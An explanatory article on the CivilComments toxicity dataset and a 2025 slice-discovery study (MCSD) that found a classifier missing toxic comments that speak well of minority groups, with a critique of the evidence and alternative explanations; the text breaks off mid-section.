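# How toxicity classifiers trained on CivilComments miss toxic comments that speak well of minority groups

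## The CivilComments data and the two ways a classifier can be wrong

CivilComments is a public archive of about two million comments that readers posted on news websites between 2015 and 2017. Crowd raters, people recruited online to label texts, marked how toxic each comment is. For part of the archive, they also marked which groups of people each comment mentions. Researchers use the labeled comments to train and test toxicity classifiers, programs that pick out comments a moderator should hide or review.

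A toxicity classifier can flag a harmless comment or let a toxic one through. Early work focused mostly on the first error. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) published the labelled data and audited Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's sister organisation Jigsaw. It found that harmless comments tended to score too high for toxicity when they discussed certain groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reported the opposite error in a classifier that Yu, Zou and colleagues trained on the same archive. The classifier passed toxic comments as harmless, and many of them spoke well of minority groups. These reports do not contradict each other, because one classifier can make both errors. How much either report shows depends a good deal on what "toxic" means in this data.

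### Where the comments came from

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. About 50 English-language sites used it, according to TensorFlow, the Google software project whose catalogue distributes the data. One was the National Catholic Reporter, whose editor wrote in *Why are all the comments closed on this site?* (Coday, 2017) that some 3,800 people had registered there and posted about 125,000 comments in 14 months. The editors liked the plugin, partly because it let commenters moderate one another. But the company behind it needed money to keep going, searched for most of a year without finding any, and closed in December 2017.

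The Civil Comments platform left its public comments in an open archive that anyone may reuse. The archive includes each comment's text, the article it appeared under and when it was posted. It has no user ids, so people working with the data can't tell who wrote which comment.

### What the raters answered

Jigsaw paid for the labels. Its instructions to raters, reproduced in notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, began "Rate the toxicity of this comment" and offered four answers. A "very toxic" comment was very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make you leave the discussion or give up on sharing your view. A "toxic" comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to do so. The other two answers were "hard to say" and "not toxic".

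So the definition is about how a comment affects a conversation. A comment can be toxic just because it is rude, even if it expresses no hatred of any group. An invented example is "Gay couples deserve every right the rest of us have, and if you can't see that you're a pathetic bigot." The writer supports gay couples but also insults the reader, so raters who follow the instructions could reasonably call the comment toxic.

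The data record, for each comment, the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". By convention, a comment counts as toxic when that share is at least one half. "Very toxic" therefore counts the same as "toxic", "hard to say" lowers the share just as "not toxic" does, and a tie makes the comment toxic. Jigsaw describes using up to ten raters per comment, and far more for a few comments as a check on the raters, but Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that 66% of the 1.25 million comments analysed there had exactly four. Two votes are enough to label those comments toxic, and raters often disagree, so ties are not rare. Raters also saw each comment without the one it replied to, so they could not know whether a sharp remark answered a sharper one.

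### What an identity label records

Annotators also answered separate questions about which identities a comment mentions. One was "What genders are mentioned in the comment?", with male, female, transgender, other gender and no gender as the possible answers. Others covered sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. The answers were again converted to fractions. People labeled the identities because a keyword search would miss many mentions. Borkan and colleagues give the example of "same-sex marriage", which refers to gay people without using any of the usual terms for them.

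An identity label records that a comment mentions a group, but not who wrote the comment or what the writer's attitude is. One of Jigsaw's sample comments tells the LGBT community to continue to stand strong. No rater called it toxic, and 80% of those who answered the identity questions said it mentions gay or lesbian people. A comment abusing gay people could have the same identity label. Another sample comment asks why anyone would assume that the nurses in a story were women. It has a "female" label of 0.8, though it neither praises nor attacks women and anyone could have written it.

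CivilComments has no column for a comment's attitude toward the group it mentions. A researcher can pull out every comment that mentions Muslims in a few seconds, but to find the ones that speak well of Muslims, someone has to read them or trust another program to do so.

### Sizes and base rates

Borkan and colleagues describe 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, of which about 450,000 also have identity labels. Other papers describe the same archive as two million comments. The main training file holds 1,804,874 comments, and two smaller test files bring the total to 1,999,514. By TensorFlow's counts, 448,000 comments across the three files have identity labels, including 405,130 in the training file. The identity subset is not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of it so that raters would see mentions of identity often enough.

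The base rate is the share of comments in a set that are toxic. It differs widely between groups, as the counts from Borkan and colleagues show.

| Comments that mention | Number of comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| anything at all (the whole set) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| heterosexuality | 1,291 | 22.8% |
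| homosexuality | 10,997 | 28.4% |

Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, repeated the count on the full two million comments and got almost the same figures: 8.0% overall, 28.3% for homosexuality and 21.1% for transgender people.

A toxic comment that mentions homosexuality may insult gay people, their opponents, or another commenter over something else entirely, so the last row of the table does not show what share of comments attack gay people. Heterosexuality also has a high rate, which suggests that toxicity depends on how contentious the subject is as well as on the group mentioned, though 1,291 comments are too few to be sure. More than seven in ten of the comments that mention homosexuality are not toxic.

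The gap between 8% and 28% nonetheless means that a mention of gay people helps a classifier predict the toxic label in this data. Borkan and colleagues warn that machine-learning systems will often pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels. A classifier that relies too heavily on such mentions will flag harmless comments.

### From text to score to flag

A typical classifier contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training runs labelled comments through the program and adjusts these numbers slightly to bring its outputs closer to the raters' labels. After training, the numbers stay fixed. To score a new comment, the program splits it into words and pieces of words and computes a single number from them, usually between 0 and 1. This score is best understood as an estimate of how likely raters would be to call the comment toxic, and it does not measure harm.

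A site must choose a threshold before it can act on the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags every comment that scores above 0.5 and passes the rest. It may hide a flagged comment or queue it for a human moderator. The site can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones.

A classifier over-flags when it marks a non-toxic comment as toxic (a false positive) and under-flags when it marks a toxic comment as non-toxic (a false negative). The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 comments, of which 80 are toxic, the same rate as in the archive.

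| | Raters called it toxic | Raters did not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 50 (correct) | 20 (over-flagging) |
| Classifier passes it | 30 (under-flagging) | 900 (correct) |

This classifier labels 950 of 1,000 comments correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but it misses 30 of the 80 toxic ones. Its accuracy is high despite these misses because so few of the comments are toxic. A program that never flagged anything would miss all 80 and still score 92%. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error the same way. A classifier with 10 misses and 40 wrongful flags would score 95% too, although moderators using it would miss a third as many toxic comments and see twice as many wrongful flags.

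Real classifiers look much like this. Yue tested one built on DistilBERT, a compact language model, and trained at least partly on CivilComments labels. At its usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 49.8% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. Since 7.6% of the comments in the test were toxic, its accuracy works out to about 94.8%, even though it missed half of the toxic comments. Yue also lowered the threshold until the classifier flagged as many comments as the raters had called toxic. It then caught 62.7% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others, which lowered its accuracy to about 94.3%. Choosing between the two thresholds by accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that misses more toxic comments.

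Some classifiers trained on CivilComments over-flag instead. Duchêne and colleagues trained sixteen on a version from which they had removed 90% of the comments without any toxic label, so that toxic examples were no longer rare. Across toxicity and five narrower labels, such as insult and threat, these classifiers caught between 71% and 93% of what they should have flagged, but more than half of each classifier's flags were wrong.

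Accuracy is also a poor way to compare groups because their base rates of toxicity differ. Suppose the invented classifier handles comments that mention homosexuality exactly as it handles the rest, missing 37.5% of toxic comments and wrongly flagging 2.2% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 such comments, about 284 are toxic and the classifier misses about 106 of them. Its accuracy falls to 88% only because more of the comments are toxic. It is therefore safer to look at the error rates among toxic and non-toxic comments separately.

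### Slices, and the exact claim

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property, such as mentioning Muslims or being under twenty words long. An error slice is one on which a model is wrong much more often than on the data as a whole. When the data has a column for the property, researchers can identify an error slice by counting the model's mistakes. The data has no column for supportive comments, which express a positive attitude toward a minority group. So Yu and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar comments that the classifier tended to get wrong, then looked at what the comments had in common.

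Their classifier correctly labeled 90.9% of non-toxic comments and 61.2% of toxic ones. In the slice of toxic comments that the algorithm picked out, it correctly labeled only 25.2% and labeled the rest non-toxic. Yu and colleagues read comments from that slice and found that most took a positive attitude toward minority groups defined by gender, race or religion.

The claim is that the classifier misses some comments that are both toxic and supportive. The message telling the LGBT community to stand strong is supportive but not toxic, so a classifier that passes it is correct. The claim doesn't cover how often supportive comments are toxic, or what share of those toxic comments the classifier misses, because nobody has counted the supportive comments in the archive. Yu and colleagues conclude more broadly that the classifier tends to pass any comment that is "excessively positive" about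 a minority group, and that some of the comments it passes are toxic. They do not define how positive a comment must be to count as excessively positive. The classifier is wrong only when the comment it passes is toxic.

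## The 2025 search that found a slice of missed toxic comments

Yu and colleagues posted their paper in January 2025 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in March 2026. The paper mainly presents a general search method, and most of its experiments use photographs. Of its several case studies, only a short one on CivilComments uses text.

### What the search looks for

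The search starts with a trained classifier and validation data, which are labelled examples the classifier did not train on. Training examples would be of little use because a large classifier usually gets nearly all of them right. The search aims to find an error slice in the validation data whose members share something a person can describe.

*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that detects cars well in general but does poorly on vintage ones. Someone who learns this can collect more pictures of vintage cars. A list of the program's worst mistakes would be less useful, because it might mix vintage cars with blurred photographs and mislabelled trucks, making it unclear what to collect.

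It is hard to measure whether texts or pictures have something in common. Researchers had mostly tested search methods by checking whether they recovered error slices that were already known. That doesn't help with a slice nobody has thought of, so Yu and colleagues devised manifold compactness, a measure that doesn't require knowing the slices in advance.

### Linking similar comments

To compute it, they first used BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each comment into an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar wording and subject matter, so the embeddings determine which comments count as alike. The toxicity classifier under study is a separate copy of BERT-base that they trained further on labelled comments. The copy that produced the embeddings had no training on toxicity.

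The program then links each comment to the ten others whose embeddings are closest to its own. These links run one way, so a comment on an unusual subject still links to ten others even if no other comment links to it.

The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links that start and end inside it, divided by the number of comments in it. Since every comment has ten outgoing links, the score can't exceed 10. A score of 8 means that, on average, eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also members. A random 5% of the comments would score about 0.5.

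The word "manifold" comes from the idea that real texts or photographs fill only a thin, curved part of the space of all possible embeddings. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, and links between near neighbours follow the curve better than straight-line distance does. Yu and colleagues support this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men are a narrower category than blond people, so a good measure of likeness should rate them as more alike. Variance, the usual measure of spread, was higher for blond men (39.6) than for blond people (36.2), so it ranked them the wrong way round. Compactness rose every time they narrowed the category. A comparison on chest X-rays gave the same result.

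They made no such comparison on comments, so it is uncertain how well compactness indicates shared meaning there, especially shared attitude. Two comments about same-sex marriage may well have similar embeddings while taking opposite sides, and two others may have similar embeddings because both are long and formal.

### Trading error against likeness

The search also uses the loss on each comment, which measures how far the classifier's score was from the right answer. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A toxic comment has a loss of about 0.7 if it scores 0.5, and about 2.4 if it scores 0.09, a score at which the classifier passes it with some confidence.

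The algorithm, which its makers call MCSD, gives each comment i a weight wᵢ between 0 (out of the slice) and 1 (in it). It looks for the weights that make this total as large as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the loss on comment i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if comment j is among the ten nearest neighbours of comment i and 0 otherwise. The first part adds up the losses in the slice. The second part counts the links inside it, and λ (lambda) sets how much each link counts relative to the loss. The weights can add up to at most a fraction α (alpha) of the number of comments. Without that cap, the largest slice would always have the highest total, since adding a comment never lowers it.

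Fractional weights make the problem easier for optimisation software. At the end, the algorithm keeps the comments with the highest weights, up to the cap. Yu and colleagues prove that at least one best solution uses only weights of zero and one, given a condition that a large, sparse set of links will probably meet.

In an invented example that shows what λ does, the classifier missed five toxic comments, with losses of 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the slice may hold three. The last three comments are neighbours of one another. The first two each have their ten neighbours elsewhere in the data, and no link joins them to the other three.

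| Losses of the three chosen | Sum of losses | Links inside | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2.4, 2.0, 1.9 | 6.3 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 5.7 | 6 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

Three comments that are all neighbours of each other have six links, because each pair is linked in both directions. With λ at 0, the search picks the classifier's three worst mistakes, whatever they are about. With λ at 0.5, it picks the three neighbours, even though the classifier did slightly less badly on them. The choice changes at λ = 0.15.

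On real data the links can matter a lot. Dividing the total by the size of the slice gives the average loss plus λ times the compactness. Yu and colleagues used a λ of 2 for the photographs of blond people. With that value, a cluster whose members each have one more inside link will have a higher total than another cluster of the same size, unless the other's average loss is at least 2 higher. That is a big gap, roughly the difference in loss between a toxic comment that scores 0.5 and one that scores 0.07. In practice the search is closer to looking for a tight cluster with many errors than to adjusting a list of the worst errors.

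### From validation comments to new ones

So far the slice is only a list of validation comments. To check it on new comments, Yu and colleagues train a small neural network to distinguish slice members from other comments by their embeddings. They run this network on separate test data and keep the comments it rates most likely to belong to the slice, up to the same share α. All their accuracy figures come from the test data.

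This is a fairly demanding check. The small network takes only a test comment's embedding as input, without the classifier's score, so it cannot select comments based on whether the classifier got them wrong. The test comments also come from articles that appear in no other part of the data. Yu and colleagues took this split from *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of training methods, which took it from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets. If accuracy is still low in the test slice, one peculiar comment thread is unlikely to be the cause.

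The data, however, almost certainly includes each comment once for every identity group it mentions. A comment that mentions both women and Muslims would appear twice, and comments that mention none of the eight groups would be left out. Yu and colleagues give the data's size as 244,436 comments, which matches the total of the 148,304 training, 24,278 validation and 71,854 test entries in *Change is Hard*. The test figure equals the sum of the sizes of the eight identity groups in *WILDS*, which overlap.

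One consequence is that 17.9% of the test entries are toxic, compared with 8% of the whole archive. Another is that the search may favour comments that mention several groups. Copies of a comment have identical embeddings, so they are normally each other's nearest neighbours, and they have identical losses. If a missed comment mentions three groups, its three copies therefore already form a small cluster of errors. The effect is probably modest, since two extra copies can fill only two of a comment's ten links.

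### The results on CivilComments

Yu and colleagues searched the toxic and non-toxic comments separately. Accuracy is the share of comments that the classifier flags in the toxic group and the share that it does not flag in the non-toxic group. Yu and colleagues also ran three older search methods on the same classifier.

| Search method | Toxic: accuracy in slice | Non-toxic: accuracy in slice | Toxic: compactness | Non-toxic: compactness |
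|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (all comments) | 61.2% | 90.9% | | |
| MCSD | 25.2% | 60.8% | 8.56 | 7.67 |
| PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 96.5% | 1.65 | 2.99 |
| Spotlight | 48.6% | 91.0% | 5.10 | 7.33 |
| Domino | 56.1% | 87.9% | 5.98 | 6.55 |

The toxic slice that MCSD found, where Yu and colleagues saw mostly supportive comments, is small. They set α at 5% for sets of fewer than 5,000 validation examples and at 1% for larger ones. The validation data should contain roughly 4,350 toxic entries if its proportions are like those of the test data, so the 5% setting would apply. The test slice would then be about 640 of the 12,879 toxic entries, and the classifier missed about 480 of those 640. It missed about 5,000 toxic entries overall, so roughly nine in ten of its misses lie outside the slice. Catching every toxic comment in the slice would raise the overall catch rate only from 61% to about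 65%.

There could be other clusters of missed comments with quite different content. One can look for them by removing the first slice and running MCSD again. Yu and colleagues show the result of a second search of the photographs of blond people, but not of the comments.

### How the older methods compare

Spotlight, from *The Spotlight* (2021), looks for a point among the embeddings where the surrounding comments have high losses, and selects the comments nearest to it. Domino clusters comments with a statistical model that uses both the embeddings and the classifier's predictions. PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), reduces each embedding to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence, and clusters the result with a similar model.

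On toxic comments, the other three methods found slices that were 5 to 15 percentage points worse than average, while MCSD's slice was 36 points worse. MCSD's lead in compactness is less impressive than it looks, because compactness is one of the two things MCSD is designed to maximise, and the other methods don't use it.

A better test of the method is dcbench, a benchmark of 886 image-classification problems whose makers marked the error slices beforehand. They created some of these slices by, for example, mislabeling one kind of picture. MCSD's slices matched the marked ones more closely than the other three methods' slices did. This is good evidence that MCSD can find real error slices, at least in photographs. The CivilComments run has no equivalent score because nobody marked slices in the comments beforehand.

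Yu and colleagues describe the content of MCSD's slice only, so it is unclear whether the older methods also found supportive comments. If Spotlight's slice had the same theme, the finding would depend less on how one algorithm measures similarity.

### The slice of wrongly flagged comments

The table's results for non-toxic comments have had much less attention, though they are at least as striking. In the non-toxic slice that MCSD found, the classifier wrongly flagged 39.2% of the comments, more than four times its usual rate of 9.1%. In the toxic slice, the miss rate was a little under twice the usual one.

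This slice is also small. At the 1% setting, it would hold about 590 of the 58,975 non-toxic test entries, including about 230 of the roughly 5,400 wrongful flags. Across the test data, the classifier made slightly more wrongful flags than misses.

The classifier is too lenient in one region of the data and too strict in another. Yu and colleagues do not describe the content of the wrongly flagged comments or give examples. They may be harmless comments that name an identity group, a kind that Borkan and colleagues found in 2019 scored too high, or they may be something else.

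The older methods mostly failed here. The classifier did no worse on Spotlight's slice than on the non-toxic comments as a whole, and it did better on PlaneSpot's. Spotlight's slice was nearly as compact as MCSD's, so a classifier doesn't necessarily do badly on a tight cluster of comments. *The Spotlight* warns that its method can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none. Someone who had relied on Spotlight alone here would have missed the slice that MCSD found.

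### What the 25.2% measures

How Yu and colleagues chose λ helps explain why the 25.2% is not the share of supportive toxic comments that the classifier catches.

For the case studies, they tried seven values of λ, from 0.5 to 3. They split the validation data in half, searched one half with each value, and checked the resulting slices on the other half. They kept the values that produced a slice with accuracy well below the overall accuracy, and from these chose the one with the highest compactness. For image classifiers, the gap had to be at least 15 percentage points. They don't give the required gap for comments.

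Low accuracy was thus a condition for choosing a slice, so finding it in the chosen slice is no surprise. A classifier that misses 39% of toxic comments is also bound to do worse in some neighbourhoods than in others. But the selection doesn't fully explain the result, and there is a real region where this classifier misses most of the toxic comments. The gap of 36 points is over twice the minimum required for images, and it held up on new comments from other articles.

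The accuracy in the slice depends on the search settings, though. Yu and colleagues published the accuracy at each setting for the photographs of blond people, using the same classifier and photographs throughout. The classifier labeled 76.4% of these photographs correctly overall, but its accuracy in the slice was 18.1% with λ at 0.8, 33.8% with λ at 2 and 45.1% with λ at 3. Changing the size of the slice had a larger effect, with accuracy ranging from 19.2% for a slice of 1% to 67.7% for a slice of 30%. The 25.2% for comments would presumably shift in a similar way, so it is better treated as one value in a range than as a fixed property of the classifier.

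The larger problem is that the search selected the region for its errors, and people described the region afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test data contains 3,000 toxic comments that speak well of a minority group, and that the classifier catches 1,800 of them, or 60%, which is about its normal rate. The 1,200 misses will not be spread evenly, so a search could still find a region of 640 comments in which the classifier catches only 160. Almost all the comments there would be supportive, and a reader might conclude that support misleads the classifier, even though it is no worse at catching supportive toxic comments than toxic comments in general.

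The published figures don't rule this out. To do so, someone would have to collect toxic comments that speak well of minority groups, without using the classifier's scores to choose them, and count how many the classifier catches.

The figures also leave out harmless comments in the same region, because Yu and colleagues searched for this slice among toxic comments only. They don't report how many non-toxic comments have similar embeddings or how the classifier treats them. The misses are easier to justify if there are many, since passing comments of this kind would then usually be the right decision.

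### Attempts at repair

An error slice is most useful if it helps someone improve the model. Yu and colleagues tested this with faces and chest X-rays. They retrained the classifiers after adding training examples that matched each slice's description, such as photographs of blond men. For comparison, they also retrained them with the same number of randomly chosen examples. They judged the results mainly by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the predefined group where it is least accurate.

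| Training data | Faces: worst-group accuracy | X-rays: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| With random additions | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| With additions matched to the slice | 59.8% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy barely changed for faces and rose by two points for X-rays, so the gains for the worst group did not reduce accuracy for the rest.

They did not try this with comments. They could have done so without a label for supportive comments, because one of the face slices, women in vintage-style photographs, had no label either, and they handled it by adding the pictures in the slice. Comments carry an extra risk, because adding toxic comments that praise a group might teach a classifier to flag the praise instead of noticing the insults.

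## What the ten published comments show

Yu and colleagues based their description of the slice as supportive on a comparison they made after the search. They drew ten comments from the slice and ten from all the toxic comments, and asked ChatGPT for the main difference between the two sets. They then checked the slice comments themselves and broadly agreed with the answer.

### From ChatGPT's answer to "excessively positive"

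In a single sentence, ChatGPT described the slice comments as "detailed, historical, and ethical discussions" that criticised conservatism and offered "a defense of marginalized groups". Yu and colleagues then read the comments themselves and kept only the last part of that description, writing that most of the comments took a positive attitude toward minority groups. They left out the parts about style and politics, though a classifier could respond to either.

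The procedure was quick and informal. Asking for the main difference between two sets of ten comments will produce an answer even if the sets differ only by chance. The second set came from all toxic comments, including those the classifier caught, so at best the answer describes how the slice differs from toxic comments in general. It can't explain why the classifier misses these comments and catches others on the same subjects.

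When Yu and colleagues read the comments themselves, they knew which ones came from the slice and what ChatGPT had written about them. They report that the comments were "mostly" positive but give no count. They may also have checked only the ten sampled comments. If seven of ten randomly chosen comments were supportive, the share in the whole slice could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

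The wording of the conclusion also varies, from "excessively positive" in the main text to just "positive" in the appendix. "Excessively" suggests gushing praise, perhaps so gushing that raters objected to it. None of the published comments is gushing, so "positive" is more accurate.

### Sorting the ten

The appendix gives each comment's id and roughly its first hundred characters, and most of these excerpts break off mid-sentence. Yu and colleagues read the full texts, so they may have seen support that the excerpts leave out. The table below sorts the comments using only the excerpts.

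| What the printed part expresses | Attitude toward a minority group |
|---|---|
| Transgender people "just want to exist and live" and are not the ones asking for special treatment | Supportive |
| The Kingdom of Hawai'i has a long, proud history of diversity and inclusion | Supportive |
| The US Catholic Church has noticed only in 2017 that racism is rife | Unclear |
| Another commenter has misunderstood whether someone named Judge supported same-sex acts | Unclear |
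| Black people and the Ku Klux Klan are both Christian, so cross burning is about race and not religion | Unclear |
| Donald Trump is not a deep thinker, and neither is anyone who supports "this stupid rule" | Unclear |
| It isn't racist to shun people who want those who leave or insult Islam killed | Not supportive |
| The liberals' leader has an IQ below 70 | Not supportive |
| Another commenter should go outside and is too invested in a narrative | Not supportive |
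| Peter Griffin, a character in a television cartoon, proves that the common man is a fool | Not supportive |

Only two of the ten comments are clearly supportive, and one of those praises a former kingdom more than any minority group. Some of the four unclear comments may also be supportive. The one about the Catholic Church sounds impatient on behalf of people who face racism, and the one about Trump would be supportive if the "stupid rule" restricted a minority. If all four were supportive, the total would be six of ten, which barely justifies "mostly".

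Some of the other four could also change category once read in full. The comment about Islam might go on to defend people who leave the religion. The cartoon comment is short and ends with a full stop, so the appendix seems to print all of it and its category probably can't change. It mentions no minority group and may be in the data only because someone counted "the common man" as a mention of men. The insult to the liberals' leader also fits poorly with ChatGPT's description of the set as critical of conservatism.

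The comparison sample helps more. About half of its ten comments are hostile or demeaning toward a group, or look that way in print. They include a white-nationalist slogan, a remark about "hot black women" and a complaint about annoying Catholics, Buddhists and Muslims. In the slice sample, only the comment about Islam comes close. So the two samples seem to differ, most clearly in that the slice has few attacks on minority groups. That is a weaker finding than an abundance of praise would be, and it has a simpler explanation. A classifier that had learned to recognise attacks on groups would tend to miss toxic comments that insult a politician or another commenter instead.

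### How a supportive comment can be toxic

The published comments also don't show why raters objected to the supportive ones. At least four reasons are possible, and each calls for a different remedy. The short examples below are invented unless a source is named.

A comment that praises a minority group may be toxic because it insults the group's opponents, as in "My Muslim neighbours are kinder than any of you clowns." Only the word "clowns" is toxic. The comment about Trump's rule would fit this pattern if the rule restricted a minority. The comments about Hawai'i and transgender people would too, if an insult comes later in either. A classifier that misses such comments needs training examples in which the same praise appears both with and without an insult, so that only the insult predicts the toxic label.

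The praise itself can also be toxic, as in "Asian children are naturally obedient and good at maths." Psychologists call one form of this "benevolent sexism." *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives the example "Women should be cherished and protected by men" and cites research in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more strongly than open hostility did. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (2019) listed condescension and flattering stereotypes among the subtle kinds of abuse that only a handful of detection methods had targeted.

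None of the ten comments is recognisably of this type. If the slice contains others that are, a site would first have to decide whether its rules forbid them. Jigsaw asked raters about rude or disrespectful comments, and they could easily disagree about whether a compliment is disrespectful. More training data would help little while the raters' labels conflict.

Sarcastic praise uses positive words to say something negative. A careful reader wouldn't count "Of course, women are never wrong about anything, how could I forget" as supportive, but a classifier may well misclassify it. *ToXCL* (2024), which presents a detector for implicit toxic speech, reports trouble with irony and gives the example of a post that begins "bruh i love white people too".

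Readers often need the preceding conversation to recognise sarcasm. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined 250 posts to see why context affected how toxic they seemed. In about 13% of the 64 toxic posts, context was crucial for detecting sarcasm. That is only about eight posts, but they suggest that showing raters and the classifier the comment the writer was answering could help. The ten comments include no clear case of sarcastic praise. The one about the Catholic Church is sarcastic, but it mocks the Church without praising anyone.

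Finally, the label may be wrong. Suppose two of four raters mark "Trans people deserve to be left in peace" as toxic, perhaps because they disagree with it. The comment then counts as toxic in the data, and a classifier that passes it is scored as wrong even though the comment is harmless. The printed parts of the comments about Hawai'i and transgender people contain nothing rude, so either comment could be mislabeled, unless the rudeness comes later in the text.

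Doubtful labels often turn up when people inspect a program's errors. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), which tested programs that mark the toxic words in a text, found doubtful labels in 23.5% of the errors sampled from one dataset and 40.9% from another. Those figures combine misses with wrongful flags, and marking words is a different task, so they are weak evidence of the rate in this slice. The remedy for a wrong label is to correct it, because training on the comment as a toxic example would teach the classifier to flag harmless support.

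### Length, tone and swearing

Even if most of the slice is supportive, the classifier may miss these comments for another reason, such as their length. Raters may call a long comment toxic because of a single rude phrase, but a classifier computes one score from the whole text and may give that phrase little weight among many neutral sentences. Long comments may also have similar embeddings, which would lead the search to group them. If people who defend a minority write longer comments than people who attack one, a slice of long comments will be mostly supportive.

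In the invented figures below, the classifier misses 60% of long toxic comments and 30% of short ones, whatever their attitude.

| Toxic comments | Long: missed | Short: missed | All: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 420 of 700 (60%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Other | 180 of 300 (60%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |

The classifier misses more of the supportive toxic comments than of the other toxic comments (51% against 39%) only because more of the supportive ones are long. A moderator would still face the higher miss rate, but training the classifier on more supportive comments would be the wrong fix, because it would do just as badly on long toxic comments about other subjects.

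Slight evidence suggests that length plays a part. ChatGPT called the slice comments "detailed", and only one of the ten seems short enough to fit in the space the appendix allows, compared with four of ten in the other sample. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A formal tone could have the same effect. A toxic comment that discusses church history or the meaning of cross burning uses many of the same words as harmless comments on those subjects, and the classifier was trained on far more harmless comments than toxic ones.

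A classifier may also rely too heavily on swearing. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) tested Perspective on 18 harmless comments that contained swear words, and Perspective rated all 18 as toxic. A classifier that relies on swearing this heavily would probably score toxic comments without swear words too low.

A classifier can miss mildly worded toxic comments even when they don't praise anyone. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) printed the first ten comments labelled toxic that its model had classified as non-toxic. In one, the commenter wanted more traffic police to catch "all the idiots who speed", and another was a sarcastic remark about knives and guns.

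The ten comments from the slice only partly support this explanation. None of them contains a swear word as printed, but neither does any comment in the comparison sample, so swearing doesn't separate the two sets. Three of the slice comments contain fairly blunt insults ("stupid", "fool" and the jibe about a low IQ). If the classifier missed those three, mild wording can't be the whole reason. It may have caught them, though, because it caught about a quarter of the slice and the appendix doesn't show which of the ten it missed.

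### What nobody has measured

Yu and colleagues did not measure what share of the slice is supportive, or how often the classifier misses supportive toxic comments in general. They could have measured the share by mixing comments from the slice with other toxic comments and asking several people to judge each comment's attitude without knowing which ones came from the slice.

They also did not compare these comments with equally long and equally polite toxic comments on other subjects, such as taxes or ice hockey. This comparison would best distinguish between the explanations. If the classifier missed those other comments just as often, praise for minorities would have little to do with the problem.

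People often describe a slice without testing the description, which is risky. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computing students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object-detection model was failing. The researchers then gathered more photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below normal.

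Of the testable descriptions, 61% were correct for slices found by Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with 35% for random sets of the model's errors. So the search methods seem to help, though only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant, and many descriptions were still wrong.

Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about as often as the rest. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a search can pick out the failures within a group that the model otherwise handles well, which may also have happened with the supportive comments. All three people who viewed the same slice gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. The experiment used photographs and did not include MCSD, so its percentages don't carry over to the comments.

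Anyone could easily reduce some of this uncertainty by looking up the full comments and the share of raters who called each one toxic, since the appendix gives the ten ids and the archive is public. That would show whether the comment about transgender people ends in an insult, and whether just half or nearly all of its raters called it toxic. The date of the comment about Trump, and the article it appeared under, might also help identify the "stupid rule".

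## How praise for a group can lower a toxicity score

Yu and colleagues think that their classifier learned to treat a positive attitude toward minority groups as a sign that a comment is harmless. Ordinary training could produce this result, because a classifier learns which wordings are associated with toxicity on average. If most comments with a certain wording are harmless, that wording will lower the score of every comment that contains it, including toxic ones.

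### The effect in odds

The odds that a comment is toxic are the number of toxic comments of its kind divided by the number of non-toxic ones. Based on counts from Borkan and colleagues, 28.4% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, so the odds are 28.4 to 71.6, or about 0.40.

Among 1,000 comments that mention homosexuality, 284 are toxic and 716 are not. Suppose supportive wording appears in 10% of the toxic comments and 40% of the others. (These percentages are invented, since nobody has counted.) Then about 28 toxic comments and 286 non-toxic ones contain supportive wording, so a comment with that wording has about a 9% chance of being toxic, compared with 28% for all comments that mention homosexuality.

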